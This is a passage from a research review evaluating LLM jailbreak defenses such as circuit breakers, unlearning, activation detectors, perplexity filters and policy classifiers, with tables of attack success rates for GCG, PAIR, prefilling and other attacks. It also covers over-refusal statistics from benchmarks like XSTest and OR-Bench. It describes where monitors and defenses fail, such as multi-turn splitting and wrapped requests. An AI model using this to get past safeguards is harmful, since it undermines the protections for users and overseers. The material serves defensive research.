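Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on HarmBench requests. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, so lower is better for the defense.

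| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
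| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Altered input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

AutoDAN evolves fluent wrappers by trial and error, and TAP-Transfer replays prompts that TAP produced on another model. The last two attacks change the numbers the model computes with instead of the prompt's wording. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot couldn't do this.

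R2D2 beat circuit breakers on GCG, the attack it had trained on, but let through most of the TAP-Transfer and PAIR attacks. It would have looked like the better defense if tested only on GCG and its relatives. But distance from GCG alone doesn't explain its failures, because it did well against human-written jailbreaks and translation, which look nothing like a GCG suffix. Some of this success may come from broad refusal, since R2D2 refused 10.6% of 500 ordinary requests from real users, compared with 2.0% for the original Mistral and 3.4% for Mistral with circuit breakers. R2D2 also started from a different version of Mistral than the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

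Some of the Llama-3 results are weak evidence of transfer, although the results look even better overall. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of AutoDAN to zero, but the original model answered only 3.7% of harmful requests in AutoDAN wrappers, compared with 12.4% of plain ones, so the wrappers had already made it safer. Prefilled answers are a much better test, because they worked 84.9% of the time on the original model and 3.3% of the time with circuit breakers. They also get past the point at which a model would normally refuse, so a stronger tendency to refuse at the start probably can't explain the improvement.

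Zou and colleagues didn't train circuit breakers on any attacks, but they did use attacks to choose the training settings. They used prepared attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, which contains different requests from the test set. This probably explains little of the result, because a handful of settings can't store much information about an attack.

XSTest was in the retain set, so it can't serve as an independent test of over-refusal for this defense. Including it may have helped the model, since XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words and the retain loss discourages the model from reacting to them. Zou and colleagues instead measured over-refusal on the 500 ordinary requests, where Llama-3's rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

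They also used the same training data to train a simpler defense, a small classifier that read the unchanged model's activations and stopped the answer if it detected harm. On five of the Mistral tests, the classifier cut the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 14.3%, while circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, which made its test easier. Even so, its success suggests that much of the information needed to stop new attacks was already in the original model, and that circuit breakers may have mainly given the model a new way to act on it.

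Zou and colleagues' analysis of the activations does not show what the defended model was responding to. They gave the defended Llama-3 the opening of an answer with drug-making instructions, and its activations began to diverge from the original model's before it had generated a word. The opening named an illegal drug and was written as numbered steps, so the subject, the format or the harm could have caused the divergence. The results by kind of harm suggest that the defense also depends on similarity to the training data. Stronger attacks later broke these models.

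### An audit of defenses built for suffix attacks

Some defenses rely on a property of the attack, such as the gibberish in a GCG suffix, rather than on recognizing harm. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defenses that act on the prompt, mostly designed for suffix attacks, against jailbreaks in fluent language. They used six open models, 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, and a separate set of multi-turn conversations, and collected 13,800 records in total. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defense assumes about attacks and what the data should look like if that assumption fails.

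| Defense | Assumption about attacks | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing random characters breaks them | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes the request | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking words and filling them in again removes them | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Paraphrasing breaks them | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filtering | Their text is statistically unusual | 11.5% |

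None of the five defenses gave consistent protection. SmoothLLM had reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% in earlier tests, but it works by changing a few characters in the prompt, which leaves a role-play story intact. Erase-and-Check gave the same result whether it deleted a tenth of the prompt or half of it. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, flagged no prompts at any of five thresholds.

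Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts even without a defense, so the averages hide the fact that almost all the evidence of protection has to come from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. Self-Denoised Smoothing cut the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%, but the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defenses can make models less safe, citing a rise in attack success rate from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM. This is plausible because the added noise could disrupt the cues that trigger a refusal. But the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 also rose, from 0% to 11%, with Erase-and-Check. As they describe it, that defense can only block prompts, so it has no obvious way to make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. Differences of around 10 points may therefore reflect random variation or details of the set-up. The conclusion that these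 defenses fail on fluent attacks doesn't depend on differences that small.

The sixth defense, a monitor that reads a conversation after each turn, was tested on attacks that split a harmful request into innocuous parts. These multi-turn attacks succeeded in 42% of conversations, and the monitor flagged only 12% of the successful ones. DeepSeek-R1 had refused every single-turn attack, but the multi-turn attacks succeeded against it in 76% of conversations. The same conversations weren't tested without the monitor, so we can't tell whether it helped or by how much. The 42% also isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

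A defense that detects only unusual text could pass a transfer test made up of GCG and related attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) includes a perplexity detector in a comparison across twelve attack families. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the detector caught every prompt from one suffix attack on three of four models. On those three models, its average detection rate across all twelve families was between 12% and 17%.

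### Detectors that have never seen a wrapper

Training only on plain requests prevents a detector from learning wrapper features, but a wrapper may still hide the request from it. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with the detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which is designed for a defender who has no jailbreak samples and doesn't know the attack type. The detector compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with the paths of known harmless and plainly harmful prompts.

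On Llama-3, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts, the detector caught 95% of GCG prompts but only 0.2% of prompts from another suffix attack. To check whether the requests themselves explained the difference, Tehabsim and colleagues assembled 850 different harmful requests and tested each with and without a suffix. The detector caught 97% without the suffix and 0.7% with it. Because the requests were the same in both cases, the suffix caused the failure.

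The natural remedy is to give the detector examples of the attack it misses. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a quarter of the detector's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling the suffix attack. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change worsened detection across the attacks, and average detection of the other families fell from 47% to 10%. When they used ordinary harmful prompts as the replacements instead, detection barely changed on Llama-3 and fell much less on Mistral.

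The new examples improved detection of one wrapper partly at the expense of the others. This weakens a common assumption about transfer tables, that training on more attack families gives broader protection. We would expect this result if the detector was responding to how closely prompts resembled its training examples, and not only to harm. A detector can still have relevant signal when its detection rate is low. On Llama-2, a slight change in the threshold raised detection of the suffix attack from 11% to 100%, while the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

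### Attacks that recombine known techniques

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al.) argues that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tactics. If this is right, a new attack family is not an independent test of whether a defense has learned harmfulness.

A simple calculation shows how far a defense could get by recognizing familiar tactics. Suppose a defense can't detect harm at all, but it recognizes a share c of the basic tactics and blocks any prompt that contains one of them. If a new jailbreak uses k tactics, and the defense has an independent chance of recognizing each, it blocks the jailbreak with probability

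1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

The jailbreaks in *WildTeaming at Scale* used about six tactics on average. If each new attack combines six independently chosen tactics, and a defense blocks any attack in which it detects at least one, then a defense that detects half of all tactics blocks 98% of new attacks, and one that detects only 30% blocks 88%. Real tactics tend to occur together, so the true figures would be lower. Still, a defense could block 98% of unseen attacks without having learned anything about harmfulness.

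Recombined attacks are still useful for measuring protection, because real attackers use them and they can succeed against a model that handles each part well on its own. The prompts in Chang and colleagues' study included 1,212 that each put one of 300 requests into one of 91 templates. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then removed both effects. The remaining differences between prompts were much more alike for models from the same pretraining run than for models from different runs. So whether a known template works with a known request depends partly on the model. Stopping a new combination is evidence that a defense is reliable, but the defense could have done it by recognizing the template.

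A more independent test would use an attack that shares no tactics with the training data, but this is hard to guarantee because tactics are so widely reused. Training the defense on plain requests or harmful answers, as in the experiments with circuit breakers and Obidov and colleagues' method, keeps jailbreak tactics out of the defense's own training data, but the underlying model's earlier safety training may still have included jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues found that some prompts in the public safety data they used also appeared in the benchmarks, so they removed those prompts from their test. Few developers publish their safety data, so outsiders usually can't make this check.

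### Which rival explanations this design excludes

Testing a defense on new attacks rules out simple memorization, as any new wording would. It can also rule out the possibility that the defense relies on wrapper features it learned in training, but only if the training data contain no wrappers. Circuit breakers and the plain-request version of Obidov and colleagues' defense meet this condition, but R2D2 doesn't. Attacks that worked well on the undefended model can't be dismissed as too weak to matter.

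These experiments only partly rule out broad refusal. Both teams measured refusals of ordinary requests, and Obidov and colleagues also used XSTest's safe prompts, but neither team reported results for harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. A defense that rejects unusual prompts, whether or not they are harmful, could therefore do well in either experiment.

This design is weakest at separating harm from the subject and format of the text. Changing the attack doesn't change the underlying request, so every column of the table covers the same dangerous subjects. Zou and colleagues removed training examples whose wording closely matched HarmBench's, but a request can concern the same subject in different words. Translation does remove the English words, and circuit breakers reduced the success of translated attacks on Llama-3 from 19.3% to 3.5%. A detector of English keywords couldn't produce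 that drop, but a model could if it represented explosives the same way in every language, or if it interrupted any detailed instructions on an alarming subject. The second kind of model would also interrupt a chemistry teacher's safety instructions, but a sample of 500 ordinary chat requests would contain few prompts like that.

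## Experiments that hold out kinds of harm

One way to test whether a defense merely reacts to particular subjects is to leave some of them out of training. Suppose a bakery forbids its chatbot to reveal recipes, supplier prices or employees' home addresses, but the developer trains a filter only on requests for recipes. If the filter reacts to words about baking, it would catch recipe requests in stories and poems but miss a request for a cashier's address.

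If the filter catches that request, words about baking can't be the reason. The filter may have learned that the bakery protects confidential information, or it may block everything except ordinary customer questions, so this test needs harmless controls too. A miss is harder to interpret, because a rule about recipes doesn't imply that addresses are also secret. A new employee who knew only that rule might make the same mistake. Likewise, nobody could infer from HarmBench's bomb requests that the benchmark also counts reproducing copyrighted text as harmful.

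### Random questions, whole categories and whole policies

The difficulty of the test depends on how researchers split the data. A random split divides questions at random between the training and test sets, so most test questions closely resemble some training question. A category split leaves a whole kind of harm, such as fraud, out of the training set. A policy split tests a classifier on policies it wasn't trained on, which may forbid things that no training policy did.

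When researchers hold out one category of harm, the training data can still contain related examples from other categories. A request for malware that steals personal data belongs under both cybercrime and privacy, so holding out either category means removing such requests from the other too.

An experiment by Fomin gives an idea of how much it can help to have similar prompts in the training data. A classifier that read a model's activations caught 71.1% of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench when each dataset was left out of training separately, but 44.6% when both were left out together. The two datasets produce similar activations in the model, so each had served as a substitute for the other. Fomin held out a type of prompt, plain harmful requests, rather than a kind of harm, but the same thing can happen when a random split puts similar questions in both the training and test sets.

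### Unlearning half of HarmBench

The most detailed results come from a random split in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which studies unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge or behavior. The paper examines whether a model that unlearns some harmful answers also loses others. As in the circuit-breaker argument, the idea is that a defender can suppress the answer and ignore the wrapper.

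They picked 100 of 200 HarmBench behaviors at random for training and kept the other 100 for testing. For each training behavior, they obtained a harmful answer from an uncensored model and a refusal from GPT-4o. The training data also included 1,000 harmless conversations but no jailbreak prompts.

Their own method, Safe Unlearning, has three goals: make the harmful answers less likely, make the refusals more likely, and preserve normal answers. The loss for the first goal simplifies to

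L = log(1 + rᵝ),

where r is the probability of the harmful answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. At the start r is 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, making the answer a hundred times less likely reduces the loss to about 0.01. Little is then left to gain from suppressing that answer further, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

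The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. The first four columns of numbers are attack success rates, and the last is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

| Training | GCG, training questions | GCG, held-out questions | PAIR, training questions | PAIR, held-out questions | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 55 | 73 | 67 | 80 | 4.0 |
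| Refusal fine-tuning | 72 | 68 | 66 | 69 | 4.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4 | 4 | 14 | 15 | 29.6 |

On held-out questions, refusal fine-tuning left the success rate at 68% for GCG and 69% for PAIR, while Safe Unlearning cut it to 4% and 15%. The gap was about as large on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

When an attack was used, refusal fine-tuning did just as badly on the questions it had been trained on as on new kinds of harm, so the newness of the harms doesn't explain its failure. Safe Unlearning's advantage over refusal fine-tuning is therefore mostly against jailbreak wrappers.

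For both defenses that worked, attack success rates on training and held-out questions were almost equal. The defenses may have generalized almost perfectly, or the two halves of HarmBench may be so alike that the split hardly tested generalization. The split was random, so it didn't keep questions about bombs out of the training set, although the paper's title suggests generalization from one kind of crime to another. On Mistral, the other main model, PAIR succeeded against Safe Unlearning on 26% of held-out questions, compared with 17% of training questions. With only 100 questions in each half, that difference could be partly chance.

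Broad refusal could also explain some of the transfer. On Llama-3.1, Safe Unlearning raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 4.0% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues also tried two settings of DPO, a common training method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The setting that suppressed harmful answers more strongly cut GCG's success on held-out questions from 34% to 2% but raised XSTest refusals from 8.8% to 35.6%.

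Over-refusal on this scale doesn't seem necessary, however. On Mistral, Safe Unlearning reduced GCG's success on held-out questions from 87% to 5%, with an XSTest refusal rate of only 7.2%. Circuit breakers had a refusal rate of only 5.2% on Llama-3.1, but they often produce nonsense instead of a refusal, and a count of refusals alone would miss any harmless questions that got nonsense.

Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test with AIR-Bench, a set of questions in 16 risk categories based on regulations and policy documents. They took 15 questions from each category and ran GCG against Llama-3.1 after Safe Unlearning on HarmBench. Many failures involved subtle harms, such as a request to sort people's profiles by nationality. In others, whether the request was harmful depended on context or policy. For example, a chemical sprayer could be a farm tool or a weapon, and only some policies would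 allow a dating script for young adults. With 15 questions per category, a single answer changes a category's score by almost seven percentage points, so the ranking of categories is uncertain. But the failures occurred where harm least resembles a dangerous recipe, as we would expect if the defense had learned a narrower concept than harmfulness.

### The form of the answers

A guide to fraud and a guide to making a weapon may both start with "Here's a plan" and continue in numbered steps, so a defense that suppressed this form would transfer from one to the other.

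Zhang and colleagues found that the form was part of what their model had unlearned. On a held-out question about causing a laboratory leak, the probability of a stock opening beginning "Here" fell from 0.230 to about 0.00000000002. But for a question about business etiquette in Japan, it barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. So the model could still use the phrase, but it could have been reacting to the alarming subject of the laboratory question.

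Suppressed openings can't explain the whole result, because prefilling supplies the opening and the defense still worked. On held-out questions, prefilling succeeded 87% of the time against Llama-3.1 without the defense and never succeeded after Safe Unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of each word in harmful answers to held-out questions, as evidence that the model had also unlearned specific harmful content. In an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of "criminal", in a phrase about contacting a criminal organization, fell from 0.510 to 0.00004. In a plan for getting a bomb through airport security, almost all the harmful actions became improbable. These included using a false ID, which had appeared in a training answer about buying a gun, and using a small bomb, which hadn't appeared in training. A manual check found the same pattern in most of the held-out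 answers.

This is good evidence that the suppression extended beyond phrases in the training data, but weaker evidence that it targeted the harmful content. A language model calculates the probability of each word from all the words before it. If the model has learned to stop and refuse at any point in a suspicious answer, the answer's next word becomes improbable whether or not it is harmful. A better test would compare the probabilities of harmful and harmless words at similar points in the same answer, or use harmless instructions on an equally alarming subject, written in the same format.

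Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions on subjects related to harmful ones. For example, a question about how a city's water supply works was matched to one about contaminating it. After Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1 gave helpful answers to 97% of the harmless questions, so it had retained the subject matter and could still explain things in detail. But it refused almost 30% of XSTest's safe prompts, probably because those are written to sound dangerous, unlike a question about how the water supply works. If so, its refusals depended partly on how harmful a question sounded.

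Many of the PAIR attacks that still succeeded involved open-ended requests, such as a persuasive article denying the scale of a genocide. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to content. Two dishonest articles can use entirely different arguments, whereas two sets of bomb instructions share most of their facts, so unlearning one article does little to suppress the other. An essay also has a different form from a list of steps, so an explanation based on form predicts the same failures. Comparing harmful essays with harmful instructions on the same subject would help separate the two explanations.

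### Circuit breakers trained on a single category

Zou and colleagues divided their training data for circuit breakers into six categories of harm, trained a separate version of Llama-3 on each, and tested every version on all six categories. The results are averages over six attacks: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, replayed prompts from TAP and GCG, prefilled answers, and altered activations.

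Each version did well on its own category. Its robustness on the others depended largely on how similar they were to the training data. Broad categories such as "Harmful and Illegal Activities" transferred better than narrow ones such as "Cybercrime".

This counts against the claim that circuit breakers disrupt a general representation of harm. If the model used one internal state for all harmful answers, examples of cybercrime should be enough to find and disrupt it. It seems more likely that the model has several overlapping states and that training affects those nearest to the examples. The better transfer from broad categories isn't strong evidence of a general concept either, because a category as broad as "Harmful and Illegal Activities" probably contains examples that resemble the other five, which would make its test categories only partly new.

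Circuit breakers appeared to generalize better in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which split the questions at random. They worked almost as well on held-out questions as on training questions. The two experiments used different versions of Llama and different training data, so the comparison is rough. Still, a defense that works almost as well on new questions as on old ones can depend a good deal on whether its training covered that category of harm.

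How much the defense depends on the category of harm varies by model. Zou and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral and found the defense "relatively robust" to a change of category. The averages also hide differences between attacks. Llama-3's averages depend mainly on the attacks that worked well without the defense, especially prefilled answers and altered activations.

### Shared weights for harmful answers

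Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found stronger transfer with a stricter split. They identified the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contribute most to one kind of harmful answer, set them to zero, and tested the model on a different kind of harm. For each pair of categories, they left out training prompts that belonged to both.

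Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, was enough to reduce harmful answers. For almost every pair of categories, removing the weights found with one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of the other kind. For instance, removing the weights found with malware also reduced hate speech and adult content, which have little subject matter in common with malware.

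Broad refusal can't explain this transfer, because Orgad and colleagues disabled the model's ability to refuse and supplied the opening of the answer for the test. They also spared weights important for ordinary instruction-following, which makes it less likely that the form of the answers explains the transfer. The separation wasn't perfect, since the altered models refused harmless questions about financial advice more often.

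But the altered models could still mostly recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The shared weights therefore seem to help produce harmful answers, while recognizing harm seems to depend largely on other parts of the model. A defense could transfer across categories by disabling these shared weights, without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

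### A direction that transfers between categories

A similar distinction applies to the clearest published table of transfer between categories, which comes from models that accept both images and text. Adding an image, even a blank one, can make such a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse this effect inside the model.

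The defense uses a "jailbreak direction", which is the difference between the model's average activations on 50 harmful prompts that it answered and on 50 that it refused. For each new prompt, the defense measures how far the image has moved the activations in that direction, compared with the text alone, and subtracts the movement if it exceeds a threshold.

To test transfer, they estimated a separate direction from each of five categories of harm and used each one on the other four. The table shows attack success rates in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model. Each row is a tested category, and each column after the first two shows which category the direction came from.

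| Category tested | No defense | From animal harm | From financial harm | From privacy | From self-harm | From violence | From the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 76.7 | – | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Financial harm | 90.7 | 25.4 | – | 19.8 | 24.6 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Privacy | 85.3 | 13.8 | 10.9 | – | 13.1 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| Self-harm | 80.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 9.5 | – | 7.6 | 8.7 |
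| Violence | 92.0 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 13.0 | – | 14.0 |

Every direction worked well on every new category. On average, a direction from a single category was at most 1.8 points worse than one from the whole dataset. Financial harm remained the hardest to defend against with every direction, so the remaining failures seem to depend more on the category tested than on the training category. Subtracting an equally large change in a random direction had almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the activations would have worked.

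The attacks were strong and the categories differed, so this is real transfer across kinds of harm. But all 100 prompts used to estimate each direction were harmful. They were grouped by whether the model had refused, so there is no reason to expect the direction to separate harmful content from harmless content. The direction restored refusal after an image had weakened it, and that effect transferred.

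The recognition of harm must then come from the model itself. Wei, Li and colleagues argue that the model could already recognize harm, since its harmful answers often included warnings that the activity was illegal or dangerous. Their defense barely changed scores on ordinary image questions, but those questions weren't about alarming subjects, so the scores don't show how the defense treats harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

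### Safety classifiers on unseen policies

A policy split tests a defense differently because the definition of a violation changes. An airline might forbid its chatbot to offer refunds, even though refunds are not dangerous. Only a classifier that takes the policy as input can enforce such a rule.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a dataset built to test classifiers on rules that do not appear in its training set. The training set has 40,000 policies assembled from about 5,000 rules, and the test set has 543 handcrafted examples. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that accepts custom categories, achieved an F1 score of 13.1% on the test set. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are violations with the share of violations that are flagged, and 100% is perfect.

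Such a low score shows that Llama Guard 3 can't enforce arbitrary rules over long conversations. But many DynaBench rules concern business practice, and a classifier could recognize weapons instructions in any form and still miss an unauthorized refund. The score therefore doesn't show that Llama Guard 3 has failed to learn harmfulness as its own policy defines it.

Even among rules that real platforms enforce, safety classifiers detect some violations much better than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested classifiers on the policies of several platforms. On Instagram's policies, their average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. One explanation is that training data contain much more hate speech than impersonation, but impersonation may also be harder to detect from text alone.

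*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compared classifiers on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether they can tell if an AI agent using the web has violated a given policy. Two classifiers trained on fixed lists of harms did poorly, with F1 scores of 34.7% for ShieldGemma and 59.5% for Llama Guard 3. Li and colleagues concluded that methods tied to fixed lists degrade sharply when the policies change, but GuardReasoner, which they also class as a fixed-policy classifier, scored 77.6%, about the same as two classifiers designed to read new policies.

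The unfamiliar format may account for some of the failures, since a record of an agent's actions looks nothing like a chat. *UniGuard* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Adding PolicyGuardBench's training policies to a small classifier's training data raised its score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely helped on two others, so learning from more policies didn't by itself produce a general ability to apply them.

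*PolicyMem* (2026) reports a more favorable result for a classifier that compares each case with stored representations of policies. The experiment used five taxonomies, or lists of prohibited content, and left out one at a time. Average AUROC fell only from 0.958 to 0.930. But harms from the omitted taxonomy may still appear in training, as violence would if another taxonomy also prohibited it. The result therefore mainly shows that the classifier can handle a new way of categorizing harm, and gives weaker evidence that it can recognize new kinds of harm.

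Image classifiers have been tested on the same pictures under different policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports that a model fine-tuned on the most permissive of five policies called everything safe and scored 0% under the other four. This is unsurprising if the permissive policy prohibited almost nothing, as in the paper's comparison of policies. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy greatly lowered scores under the two most permissive ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct decisions, generalized better from the same data, so the training method matters as well as the examples. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) likewise found that recognizing unsafe images and following a changed policy are separate abilities, and that larger models were better at the task but still far from reliable.

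A good score on unseen policies could still come from a general sense of what policies tend to forbid. Li and colleagues tested for this by deleting the one rule that a conversation violated and keeping the rest of the policy. A classifier that applied the policy should then have changed its verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues had trained to follow custom policies, did so in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B was poor at finding violations even under the full policy, so part of its 64% may reflect a habit of answering "safe". Such a habit can't explain DynaGuard-8B's result, because it usually still reported a violation after the rule was deleted.

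## Experiments that change the harm and keep the wording, or the reverse

Deleting the one rule that a conversation violates changes the correct verdict without changing the conversation. Researchers can do something similar with prompts. A detector of harm should change its answer when only the harm in a prompt changes, and keep the same answer when only the form changes.

A defense can easily meet either requirement without the other. A filter that blocks everything gives the same answer whatever the form. A filter that looks for certain words will often change its answer when the harm changes, because changing the harm usually changes some words. Tests on new attack families cover only part of the second requirement, that the answer stay the same when only the form changes, because all their prompts are harmful.

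### Harmless requests with alarming words

XSTest changes the harm with as few edits as possible. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types. Each type is safe for a different reason, such as a second meaning of a word, a figure of speech or a fictional setting. They then edited the prompts to make them clearly unsafe, for example by changing killing a Python process to killing a person.

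Refusal rates varied widely with the reason a prompt was safe. Llama 2 with its original system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe, fully refused 24 of 25 prompts with a safe context such as a video game, but only 3 of 25 requests for public information about public figures or places. Its refusals in the video-game cases usually mentioned the game, so the information that made the prompt safe affected the answer without changing the decision to refuse. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals across all ten prompt types from 38% to 14%, so the alarming words alone weren't enough to cause many of the refusals.

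XSTest was easy for later models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly, so they built a larger and harder test. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. The test has 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

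Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing the harmful prompts and refusing the hard safe ones was 0.89. Most models that looked safer also refused more harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The trade-off is avoidable, because the GPT-4 models refused many more harmful prompts than the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but about as few safe ones.

Cui and colleagues also added jailbreak defenses to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-70B. Most of the defenses increased refusals of both harmful and safe prompts. The defense that showed the model examples of how to respond blocked more harmful prompts than any other, and also more safe ones.

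### Harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers

XSTest and OR-Bench consist of plain requests, so neither would expose a defense that blocks anything in a jailbreak wrapper. To expose such a defense, WildJailbreak includes 78,706 harmless requests in wrappers. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes how language models rewrote these requests using the same jailbreak tactics as for harmful ones. In one example, a question about bias against left-handed people comes with coded terms and an instruction to ignore earlier protocols.

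The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions plus different parts of the dataset. The first three columns of numbers are attack success rates in percent, and the last two are refusal rates for harmless prompts. "Do Anything Now" is a set of human-written jailbreaks from outside WildJailbreak.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful | Wrapped harmful | Do Anything Now | Wrapped harmless, refused | XSTest safe, refused |
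|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Wrapped harmful | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 | 7.2 |
| Wrapped harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

The model trained only on wrapped harmful prompts stopped 99% of the wrapped attacks, but it also refused more than half of the harmless requests in wrappers and answered about a third of the plain harmful requests. It behaved much like a filter that responds to the wrapper instead of the harm. XSTest did not reveal the problem, because this model refused slightly fewer of XSTest's safe prompts than the model trained on all four kinds of data did.

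Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data cut refusals of those prompts from 54.8% to 2.8%, while the success rate of wrapped attacks rose only from 1.0% to 2.5%. It also cut the success rate of the outside jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0%. A likely reason is that the model could no longer do well in training just by recognizing wrappers, though the extra training data may also have helped. Harmless controls can therefore improve transfer as well as reveal what caused it.

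The 250 wrapped harmless prompts in the test came from the same process as the training prompts. The refusal rates of 1.6% and 2.8% might be higher for harmless requests in wrappers written by someone else.

Training on plain prompts gave little protection against wrapped ones, which still succeeded 57.5% of the time. Obidov and colleagues found much better transfer from plain requests, but their models already rejected most attacks. Llama 2 7B had no prior safety training in this experiment, which supports the suspicion that much of the transfer in other experiments comes from what the model learned earlier.

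### Varying the harm and the wrapper together

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo and colleagues tested both requirements with one set of prompts. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They presented each request both plain and in one of five wrappers, such as a role-play or a claim to be doing research. Each wrapper appeared equally often with harmful and harmless requests, so neither the topic nor the wrapper indicated whether a request was harmful.

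Their detector inserts a short learned marker at a fixed place before the user's text. The fixed place matters because a wrapper can otherwise change where a detector takes its readings. The detector measures how strongly selected parts of Llama-3.1-8B attend to the marker from the end of the prompt and converts the measurements into a score between 0 and 1. They trained the score on BeaverTails, a different dataset of harmful and safe prompts.

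Let μ_hw be the average score, where h is 1 for harmful requests and w is 1 for wrapped ones. The effect of harm is

τ_H = ½[(μ₁₀ − μ₀₀) + (μ₁₁ − μ₀₁)],

the effect of the wrapper is

τ_W = ½[(μ₀₁ − μ₀₀) + (μ₁₁ − μ₁₀)],

and their interaction is

τ_HW = μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ − μ₀₁ + μ₀₀.

A perfect detector, which scores every harmful prompt 1 and every harmless prompt 0, would have τ_H = 1 and the other two effects equal to 0, while a detector that responds only to wrappers would have τ_W = 1 and the others 0. Luo and colleagues measured τ_H = 0.521, τ_W = −0.094 and τ_HW = −0.257.

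The small wrapper effect is the average of two different changes, and the interaction is the difference between them. From these two values, we can infer that wrapping raised the average score of harmless requests by 0.03 and lowered that of harmful requests by 0.22. The score responded to harm in both conditions and wasn't detecting wrappers, but the wrappers hid part of the harm, which lowered the score's AUROC for telling harmful from harmless requests.

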